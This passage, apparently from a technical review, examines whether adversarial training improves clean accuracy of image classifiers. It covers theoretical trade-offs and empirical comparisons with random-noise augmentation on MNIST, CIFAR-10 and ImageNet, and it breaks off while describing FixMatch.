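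Zhang and Li's experiments on real images used only random noise. With 100 training images of the digits 2 and 7, noise lowered the squared test error from 0.215 to 0.160 at the best λ. Noise also helped at the smallest λ they tried, which contradicts the theory, and they suspect numerical problems. Random perturbations alone can therefore bring a sizeable gain, and any adversarial method would have to exceed it.

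### Perturbing the weights instead of the inputs

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies the same min-max idea to the weights. Before each update, it looks for the small change Δ to the weights that raises the loss most, and then lowers the loss at that worst point:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta+\Delta, x, y)\big]$$

Adversarial weight perturbation aims for a "flat" minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The same Taylor argument applies, with the linear term giving a penalty of γ times the norm of the weight gradient. That gradient is zero at a minimum, so the penalty there depends on the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, as in VAT, whereas random noise on the weights would penalise its trace.

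In a linear model, changing the input by δ shifts the output by wᵀδ, and changing the weights by Δ shifts it by Δᵀx, so a suitable Δ can reproduce the effect of any δ. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* extends this to non-linear models. For every input change up to a given size, some weight change has the same effect on the output, and the size of that weight change is limited by a ratio of the model's sensitivities to inputs and weights. The paper concludes that low loss around the training inputs goes with low loss around the weights, and hence with a tighter bound on test error.

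The analogy is loose in that each training example may need its own Δ to reproduce its own δ, whereas SAM applies a single Δ to all the examples in the average. The theorem also covers any augmentation that gives some probability to every point near the original input. This includes random noise, so flatness alone is not a reason to prefer adversarial examples.

### From these models to deep networks

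Deep networks break several of the assumptions in these proofs. Linear and kernel regression use fixed features, but a deep network learns its features, and adversarial training may change which ones. Zhang and Li justify their approach with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of extremely wide networks by kernel regression, but practical networks are not that wide. Ribeiro and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that their method is not intended for neural networks.

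The perturbations people use on images may also be too large for the Taylor formulas, which are accurate only while the gradient stays roughly constant. FGSM has the same limitation.

It is also unclear how ε should depend on the amount of data. Attack-resistant training sets ε according to what an attacker might do, whereas the regression results scale it as 1/√N. These proofs don't establish that the same scaling holds for image classifiers, but if it did, moving from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to the 1.2 million of ImageNet would call for an ε about five times smaller.

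The theory compares adversarial training with ridge regression, the lasso and independent noise. A random crop or rotation changes thousands of pixels together, so its effect is not weak and scattered like that of independent noise. An adversarial step has √n times the effect of independent noise, but this factor doesn't measure how it compares with a good crop.

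## Why training on strong attacks can lower clean accuracy

Making a model less sensitive to small input changes lowers test error only if that sensitivity was causing errors. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem whose most accurate classifier depends on features that a small perturbation can reverse. Training against that perturbation lowers clean accuracy on this problem, however much data there is.

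### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly related to the label.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of their noise, leaving a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is correct on 99.87 per cent of clean examples, compared with 95 per cent for a classifier that uses only the first feature.

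An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, twice η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, moving its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of the average then falls to 0.13 per cent. The attacker can reduce the first feature's magnitude only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged, so it is still right 95 per cent of the time.

Combining the features in a cleverer way doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has clean accuracy 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attack is at most

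$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy has at most 76 per cent.

The factor of 19 comes from pairs of examples that no classifier can tell apart. Take an example with label +1 whose first feature is correct. After the attack, its first feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. A clean example with label −1 whose first feature is wrong looks exactly the same. A classifier that follows the weak features gets the clean example right and the attacked one wrong. The first feature is wrong in 5 per cent of examples and correct in the other 95 per cent, so giving up one point of clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

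Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in this problem with a slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear support vector machine gives more than 99 per cent clean accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy. They prove that adversarial training sets the weights on all the weak features to zero, which leaves both accuracies at p.

Random noise of ±0.06 per feature would lower the accuracy of the average by only about 0.002 percentage points. Under a much smaller attack, with ε = 0.003 (a tenth of η), the average is still right 99.65 per cent of the time, so an adversarially trained model could keep using it.

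Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence of the same mechanism in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

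### Correct extra data can raise test error

People can still recognise a photograph after a typical attack, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for an explanation that works even when such a classifier exists. They point out that two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily with 95.2 per cent clean test accuracy and one trained adversarially with 87.3 per cent, both classify every training image correctly. The adversarially trained network does so even when the training images are attacked. Its lower clean accuracy therefore comes from worse generalisation rather than a lack of capacity.

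The first example is a regression problem with one input. The true function rounds the input to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Moving an input slightly away from a whole number does not change the correct output. Most of the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where a straight line fits them well. With 40 training examples, ordinary training finds roughly that line. Adversarial training has to keep the function flat around each training point, which produces an irregular staircase with large errors between examples. With 25,000 examples, the training set covers all the whole numbers, and adversarial training has lower test error than ordinary training.

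Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance with small training sets when they used random perturbations instead of the worst ones. When they made the true function flat everywhere, adversarial training had lower error at every sample size. So the outcome in this problem depends on whether staying flat around the training points requires a more complicated function or a simpler one.

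A second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), studies the effect in linear regression without noise. In its example, inputs have three features and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit it. Like many analyses of models with more weights than data, this one assumes that training picks the set with the smallest L2 norm, which is (0, 0, 1). The first weight is then wrong by 1, and the second is right by luck.

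We now add the input (1, 1, 0). Its correct output is also 1, so it can represent a change to the first input that keeps the label. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight fell from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rose from 0 to 0.5.

Test error depends on how much each feature varies in the population. If the features are uncorrelated and the first two have average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the test error is λ₁ times the squared error in the first weight plus λ₂ times the squared error in the second.

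| λ₁ | λ₂ | Test error with one example | Test error with the extra example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.75 |

In the last row, a correctly labelled example nearly triples the test error. In general, the reduction in test error from extra data is

$$v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, v is the change that the extra data make to the fitted weights, and w is the error that remains. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. Here v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so with λ₂ = 10 the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the test error rises by 1.75.

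Extra data cannot raise the error if all features vary equally and independently, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight. One more example, such as (1, 0, 0) with output 1, would bring the error in this problem to zero. The formula is the same whether an attack or random sampling produced the extra points, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer random augmentation. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that small perturbations may be a poor choice of extra data because fitting them improves the model's fine local detail but can increase errors in the broad structure that matters more on test data.

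Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation predicts that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and it did on subsets of CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it on the full datasets. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the benefit was largest for small training sets and shrank to zero as the sets grew, but did not become a loss. They attribute the disagreement to how the two teams initialised their networks.

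In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) show that the effect of more data can depend on the strength of the attack, using two classes with normally distributed features and a linear loss. More data improves clean performance under a weak attack, hurts it over a range of sample sizes under a medium attack, and hurts it almost from the start under a strong attack. Raghunathan and colleagues note that perturbations in the strong case are large enough to change the correct answer, which people usually try to avoid with images.

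### How far apart real image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes are so close together that accuracy and robustness must conflict. For each image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

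| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every case, the distance between differently labelled images is more than 2ε, so an attacker who can move each image by ε cannot make two of them identical.

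If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An image of a cat is at least 2r from every other class, so after such a change it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the other classes, and it is still classified as a cat. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues study, by contrast, the two classes have overlapping normal distributions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on real images comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

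The argument proves that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The definition requires the distance to every possible image of a class, which no finite training set provides. The separation is also a fairly weak property, since two images are 0.212 apart if a single pixel differs by that much. Tsipras and colleagues had already considered this reply. They argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, some of a network's accuracy may come from fragile features, and the network will lose that accuracy if adversarial training stops it from using them.

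Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that poor generalisation accounts for much of the loss of clean accuracy. With PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy was 99.84 per cent on the training images and 83.51 per cent on the test images, a gap of 16.3 points. Ordinary training reached 93.81 per cent on the test images, with a gap of 6.2 points. Adversarial training did make the network smoother. Yang and colleagues' estimate of how fast the output can change near a test image fell from 426 to 26. Smoothness of this kind tends to improve generalisation in linear classification, but here it came with worse generalisation.

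Adding dropout to reduce the overfitting closed only a small part of the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 83.51 to 85.20 per cent, but ordinary training with dropout reached 93.87 per cent. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.68 to 93.05 per cent, compared with 96.66 per cent for ordinary training with dropout.

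### Measured losses on CIFAR-10

Tsipras and colleagues trained a moderately sized residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at several perturbation sizes. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.20 per cent.

| Attack limit | Clean accuracy, half clean and half adversarial images | Clean accuracy, adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 |
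| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 |
| L2, 20/255 | 92.04 | 91.77 |
| L2, 80/255 | 88.95 | 88.38 |
| L2, 320/255 | 81.74 | 75.75 |

Pure adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points at an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255. Mixing in clean images recovers some of the lost accuracy, but never all of it. These runs predate Xie and colleagues' use of separate normalisation layers for adversarial images. At the smallest L2 limit, clean accuracy falls by less than half a point.

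MNIST is the exception. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, clean accuracy rose from 99.31 to 99.36 per cent with pure adversarial training and to 99.43 with mixed training. At 0.3, pure adversarial training lowered it to 97.37. Yang and colleagues also used a limit of 0.1, and found that clean accuracy rose by 0.11 points on a small network and fell by 0.03 on a larger one. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so 0.11 points is 11 images.

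Larger networks seem to lose less clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, plain PGD training lowered the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, by 7.9 points, from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. That figure has hardly changed since. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.49 per cent for the same architecture and limit, and 82.92 per cent for the smaller ResNet-18.

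*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why adversarial training can improve its objective while lowering clean accuracy. It splits robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until an allowed perturbation pushes them across a decision boundary. In the 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, the ordinary network has 95.2 per cent clean accuracy and 3.5 per cent robust accuracy, so its clean error is 4.8 per cent and its boundary error is 91.7 per cent. The adversarially trained network has 45.8 per cent robust accuracy, with a clean error of 12.7 per cent and a boundary error of 41.5 per cent. Adversarial training therefore added 7.9 points of clean error and removed 50.2 points of boundary error. This is an improvement if both errors count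 equally, but it makes the model worse if nobody is attacking it.

Zhang and colleagues used this split to design TRADES, a training method with an adjustable weight on the robustness part. TRADES has not consistently improved clean accuracy over PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 84.46 to 85.55 per cent for TRADES with three settings of the weight, compared with 83.51 per cent for PGD. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on ResNet-18, with 79.67 per cent for TRADES and 82.92 per cent for PGD.

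### Measured losses on ImageNet

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports results for ResNet-50 models trained with a wide range of perturbation sizes. The model trained without an attack had a clean accuracy of 75.80 per cent.

| L2 limit | Clean accuracy | L-infinity limit | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.68 | 0.5/255 | 73.73 |
| 0.05 | 75.59 | 1/255 | 72.05 |
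| 0.25 | 74.14 | 2/255 | 69.10 |
| 1 | 70.43 | 4/255 | 63.86 |
| 5 | 56.13 | 8/255 | 54.53 |

Pure adversarial training doesn't raise clean accuracy at any perturbation size, and at the smallest sizes it makes almost no difference. The L-infinity limits are larger than they look, because changing all 150,528 features of an ImageNet input by 0.5/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.76.

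Larger networks lose less clean accuracy on ImageNet as the training attacks get stronger. When the L-infinity limit rises from 0.5/255 to 8/255, clean accuracy falls by 24.0 points for ResNet-18, 19.2 for ResNet-50 and 15.0 for a ResNet-50 twice as wide. This is some evidence that limited capacity contributes to the loss on ImageNet, although capacity does not explain the CIFAR-10 result.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. The adversarially trained networks appear to be the same ones as in the 2020 study, and their accuracies were almost identical to those reported there. The network trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe scored 76.19 per cent, and most of the networks that scored lower were adversarially trained. Among the most accurate networks, Krumpl and colleagues point to those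 trained with MixUp and CutMix, two random augmentations that combine pairs of training images.

The best robust models of 2026 are more accurate than these, but they still lose clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of this loss, clean accuracy ranges from 82 to 94 per cent for robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and from 50 to 84 per cent for robust ImageNet models at 4/255. One of the strongest on ImageNet, based on the large transformer Swin-L, has 78.80 per cent clean and 62.12 per cent robust accuracy. Even compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models in the benchmark have substantially lower clean accuracy.

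Researchers choose perturbation limits (ε) such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet to measure resistance to attack, not to get the highest clean accuracy. These losses therefore show how much clean accuracy falls when models are trained for robustness, and are weak evidence about adversarial training with an ε tuned for clean data. Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a random-noise control.

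### Unlabelled and synthetic images

If a shortage of data causes the loss, more data should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with robust self-training, which needs no extra human labels:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss on the clean images and a loss on adversarial versions of them.

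Training on the ordinary model's labels helps keep the new model's predictions close to ones that already work on clean data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the new model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's.

In the three-feature example, the unlabelled data would show that the second feature varies much more than the first. Robust self-training then finds weights that fit both examples while changing the ordinary model's predictions as little as possible on typical inputs. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 1). The test error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model and 2.75 for the model that simply fits the extra example.

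Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 training, using the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and ε = 8/255. Under PGD training, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent and robust accuracy from 45.8 to 58.5 per cent. Ordinary self-training with the same images reached 96.4 per cent clean accuracy, so adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points without the extra images.

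For small ε, robust self-training had lower clean error than ordinary training at every size of labelled training set. This is useful to anyone who has unlabelled images. It is weaker evidence that adversarial examples themselves reduce clean error, because the ordinary networks were trained without the unlabelled images.

The loss function matters as well as the data. Raghunathan and colleagues also list an extension of VAT that uses the unlabelled images only to penalise changes in predictions under attack. Its clean accuracy was 83.2 per cent, lower than that of PGD training without extra images.

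*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which adversarial training benefited substantially from synthetic images, especially high-quality ones. In one line of that work, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was heading for a plateau near 90 per cent, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. If so, the perturbations do not always preserve the label, and some conflict between clean and robust accuracy would remain even with unlimited data. To measure how adversarial training affects clean accuracy, researchers would need to train an ordinary network on the same synthetic images for comparison.

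### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly looks for the examples or features that adversarial training handles badly. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) argue that adversarial training can stop a network from learning useful features. In their model, each class has two features that identify it. Sixty per cent of the examples contain both, 20 per cent only the first and 20 per cent only the second.

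Once the network has learned the first feature, ordinary training leads it to learn the second, because this removes the error on the 20 per cent of examples that lack the first. But a newly learned feature is easy to attack, and an attacker can exploit it in the 60 per cent of examples that the network could already classify. With Zhou and Pei's illustrative values, learning the second feature lowers the clean training error by 0.20 but raises the robust training error by about 0.15, so adversarial training does not lead the network to learn it.

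To address this, they guide adversarial training with the predictions of an ordinarily trained network, adjusted to make them easier to learn. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than related techniques. Unlike the weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe, these features could become robust with enough training, so guidance might help.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the drop in clean accuracy to hard training examples, such as unusual images or ones with wrong labels. An attack makes these even harder, while easy examples stay easy. In logistic regression, for instance, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of its correct label. If an attack lowers every margin by 0.8, this factor rises from 0.27 to 0.45 for an example with a margin of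 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.015 for one with a margin of 5.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that networks under PGD training eventually memorise the hard examples, and that robust accuracy on test images drops as they do. Removing the 10,000 easiest training images, a fifth of the dataset, left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.27 per cent compared with 87.19. To counter this memorisation, they soften the labels of hard examples so that the network does not have to fit them with full confidence. This method is mainly a way to improve robust accuracy, and their explanation accounts for only part of the drop in clean accuracy.

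Wang and colleagues studied training images close to a decision boundary, meaning those that an attack of only 0.8/255 can push across it. When they reduced the perturbations on these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Reducing the perturbations on the other images destroyed much of the robustness. They conclude that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary make the boundary more complicated for no benefit.

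Their method combines smaller perturbations on those images with an extra term in the loss. The term takes adversarial versions of two random augmentations of an image, blends them, and asks for a prediction that matches the same blend of the two clean predictions. The gains in clean accuracy are modest:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Method of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 | 83.69 |
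| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 | 87.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 | 58.53 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 | 59.89 |

On the wider network, the changes are smaller than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also kept the weights from the point in training when each network was most accurate against a ten-step PGD attack, and this selection favoured robustness over clean accuracy.

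Training on a range of perturbation sizes, including zero, brings clean accuracy closer to that of ordinary training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 94.19 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images, and 94.56 per cent when training included clean inputs more often. The second figure is within a point of the 95.2 per cent from ordinary training on the same architecture, although the training set-ups differ. The extra clean sampling lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 48.27 to 46.63 per cent.

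## Experiments comparing adversarial noise with random noise on images

Three early papers compare networks trained on adversarial perturbations with networks trained on random ones, using handwritten digits, small colour photographs and ImageNet.

### Handwritten digits in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues used the "permutation-invariant" version of MNIST, in which the network gets the 784 pixels as a list with no information about which pixels are neighbours. This rules out convolutional layers as well as random shifts and rotations, so noise is the main random augmentation left to compare with adversarial training. Their network used dropout and "maxout" units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs.

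Mixed adversarial training with FGSM lowered the test error from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is 84 errors instead of 94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is significant at the 5 per cent level only if one network is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 26 images.

The team then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for when to stop training. The original rule stopped training once the error on a validation set (images held out for making such choices) had not fallen for 100 passes through the data. Under adversarial training this error was nearly flat, so the team chose the length of training using the error on adversarial versions of the same images, which varied more. They then retrained on all 60,000 images. Of five runs with different random seeds, four had an error of 0.77 per cent and one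 had 0.83, for an average of 0.782.

Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14 per cent. Adversarial training removed about 36 of its 114 errors. This left it with about 16 fewer errors than the smaller ordinary network, which made 94 and was the better of the two ordinary networks. The paper gives a single figure for the large ordinary network and does not state its stopping rule, so some of the 36-error reduction may come from the change in training length.

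As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with two kinds of random noise. They report how often these networks misclassified FGSM examples:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 |
| Random +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2 |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.9 |

Random noise gave almost no protection against attack. The paper's closing summary states that adversarial training regularises a network more than dropout alone, and that control experiments with noise and L1 weight decay "failed to reproduce this effect". This probably means that noise did not lower the clean error either, but the paper gives no clean error for the noise runs, so the result is weak evidence that adversarial noise improves accuracy on ordinary data more than random noise does.

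Goodfellow and colleagues found that small rotations of the input and steps along the scaled gradient both regularised the network much less than steps along the gradient's sign. Label leaking probably does not explain the gain from FGSM, because Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images.

### Virtual adversarial training against random perturbations

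Miyato and colleagues reported errors on clean images, which the 2014 paper left out. They compared virtual adversarial training (VAT) with random perturbation training (RPT), which applies the same penalty for changed predictions but perturbs the images in a random direction. For each dataset, all the networks had the same architecture.

| Training | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
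| Ordinary | 1.11 | 6.67 |
| RPT | 0.84 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 0.79 | not reported |
| Adversarial, L2 | 0.71 | not reported |
| VAT | 0.64 | 5.81 |

The MNIST figures are averages of ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 points, and the CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.07 points. The gap between RPT and VAT is much larger than this variation on both datasets, at 20 of 10,000 test images on MNIST and 49 of 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

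For MNIST, the team set aside 10,000 training images to choose the perturbation size ε for each method separately. They searched from 0.05 to 5 for VAT and L2 adversarial training, and from 1 to 50 for RPT. The experiment therefore compares the best random perturbation with the best adversarial one, and the upper limit for the random one was ten times as high. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a random perturbation of length 50 changes a typical pixel by about 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to white, so RPT probably did not need a larger ε.

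Every method in the table used a penalty weight of 1. This is unlikely to explain the gap between RPT and VAT, because RPT also did worse than VAT in the team's test with averaged perturbations, where RPT used its best weight, 7.

L-infinity adversarial training was tuned over a much narrower range of perturbation sizes, 0.05 to 0.1, which excludes the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Its error of 0.79 per cent is close to their 0.782 per cent, but a wider search might have lowered it.

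RPT is also an exact control only for VAT, since ordinary adversarial training uses the labels and a different loss. The matching control for adversarial training would add random noise to the labelled images and train on the usual loss, but Miyato and colleagues do not report that. The 0.05-point difference between RPT and L-infinity adversarial training therefore combines the effects of the noise's direction and the loss function.

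On CIFAR-10, every network already used dropout, random flips and shifts of up to two pixels during training, so the gains from RPT and VAT came on top of light augmentation. The network's design mattered more than either method. Miyato and colleagues quote an error of 3.46 per cent for a 190-layer DenseNet, 2.35 points lower than their own VAT result.

### Random noise on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues compared several ways of perturbing training images for Inception v3, a large convolutional network. They measured clean accuracy after 90,000 updates.

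| Perturbation during training | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.8 |
| Random noise, bell-shaped | 76.6 |
| Random noise, +ε or −ε on each pixel | 76.5 |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4 |
| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3 |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4 |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9 |
| Gradient scaled to L2 length ε | 76.8 |

With 50,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the results for random noise and most of the adversarial methods are indistinguishable. None of them improved on ordinary training. FGSM with the true label did clearly worse, probably because of label leaking. The method in the last row looks better than it is because its network trained on nearly clean images. Its whole perturbation has a length of ε, which Kurakin and colleagues generally set to at most 16 brightness levels, a tiny change when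 spread over a full photograph.

The share of adversarial images in each batch had a larger effect. In a longer experiment, clean accuracy was 78.2 per cent with no adversarial images and 78.3 per cent when they made up 4 of the 32 images in a batch. It then fell to 78.1 per cent with 8, 77.6 with 16, 77.1 with 24 and 76.3 with 32. The 0.1-point rise represents only 50 more correctly classified images and may be due to chance.

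Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. If so, it should help little on ImageNet, where large networks still make many errors on their training images. A deeper version of their network fits this explanation, since it lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy instead of 0.8. However, their networks already used dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which replaces fully confident target labels with softer ones. If adversarial training had made the total regularisation too strong, weakening these other methods should have helped. Instead, clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points without dropout or label smoothing, and it also fell with less weight decay. Adversarial images may therefore reduce accuracy on ImageNet by more than their regularising effect explains. In these experiments, they also shared normalisation layers with the clean images, which later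 ImageNet studies changed.

### Results with few labels

If perturbations help mainly by reducing overfitting, they should help most when labels are scarce. Semi-supervised learning deals with this case by training a network on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. VAT and RPT can use the unlabelled images because their penalties depend only on the network's predictions.

Miyato and colleagues found the following test errors:

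| Dataset | Labelled images | RPT (%) | VAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |

With 100 labelled digits, VAT made a fifth as many errors as RPT. With 1,000, the difference was 0.31 points, less than the standard deviation of RPT over three runs (0.54). The differences on SVHN and CIFAR-10 were much larger than the variation between runs.

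Miyato and colleagues tuned only ε, using 1,000 validation images, and kept the penalty's weight at 1. For MNIST, they searched for ε between 0.05 and 10. They had allowed values up to 50 for RPT with all the labels, so the smaller maximum may have handicapped the random method here. The best perturbations for VAT were not small either. On CIFAR-10, they describe the resulting images as "on the verge of total corruption".

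There is no result for these networks trained on the labelled images alone, so the share of VAT's gain that RPT achieved is unknown. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) supplied such a baseline for VAT in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, but they did not test RPT. They thought earlier comparisons were unreliable because each team used its own network and tuned its own method hardest. They re-implemented the main methods on one architecture, WideResNet-28-2, and gave 1,000 trials of automatic tuning to each method, including training on the labelled images alone. They then replaced the tuned settings with simpler ones that worked about as well and were mostly the same for every method.

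Two of the methods rely on random changes. The Π-Model passes each image through the network twice, with different random augmentation, noise and dropout, and penalises differences between the two predictions. Mean Teacher does the same, but computes one prediction using a running average of the network's past weights, which makes the target steadier.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels (%) | SVHN error, 1,000 labels (%) |
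|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Π-Model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| VAT | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

VAT beat both random methods, the Π-Model and Mean Teacher, by at least two percentage points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it beat the Π-Model but matched Mean Teacher, which uses random changes with a steadier target. Such random changes can therefore be as good as adversarial ones on some data. When Oliver and colleagues reduced the number of labels on SVHN, VAT's error stayed fairly steady while the Π-Model's grew.

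The stronger baselines also shrank the apparent benefit of unlabelled data. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85 to 12.36 per cent, but Oliver and colleagues found a reduction from 20.26 to 16.37 per cent. They also reached an error of 13.4 per cent from the 4,000 labelled images alone, using a larger network, a different regulariser, random crops and flips, and Cutout, which blanks out a square patch of the image. VAT reached about the same error on the smaller network with 41,000 extra unlabelled images.

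They also warn about tuning, because they calculate that measuring a method's error to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation images. Nobody with 1,000 labels would have that many. Since VAT needs a well-chosen ε, some of its advantage on benchmarks might disappear in practice.

### Strong random augmentation

The random changes in the Π-Model were mild. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, asked what would happen with much stronger ones. Their method, UDA, penalises the difference between the predictions for an unlabelled image and for a version heavily distorted by RandAugment. A year later, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, simplified the idea:

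1. Flip and shift an unlabelled image at random, and compute the network's prediction.
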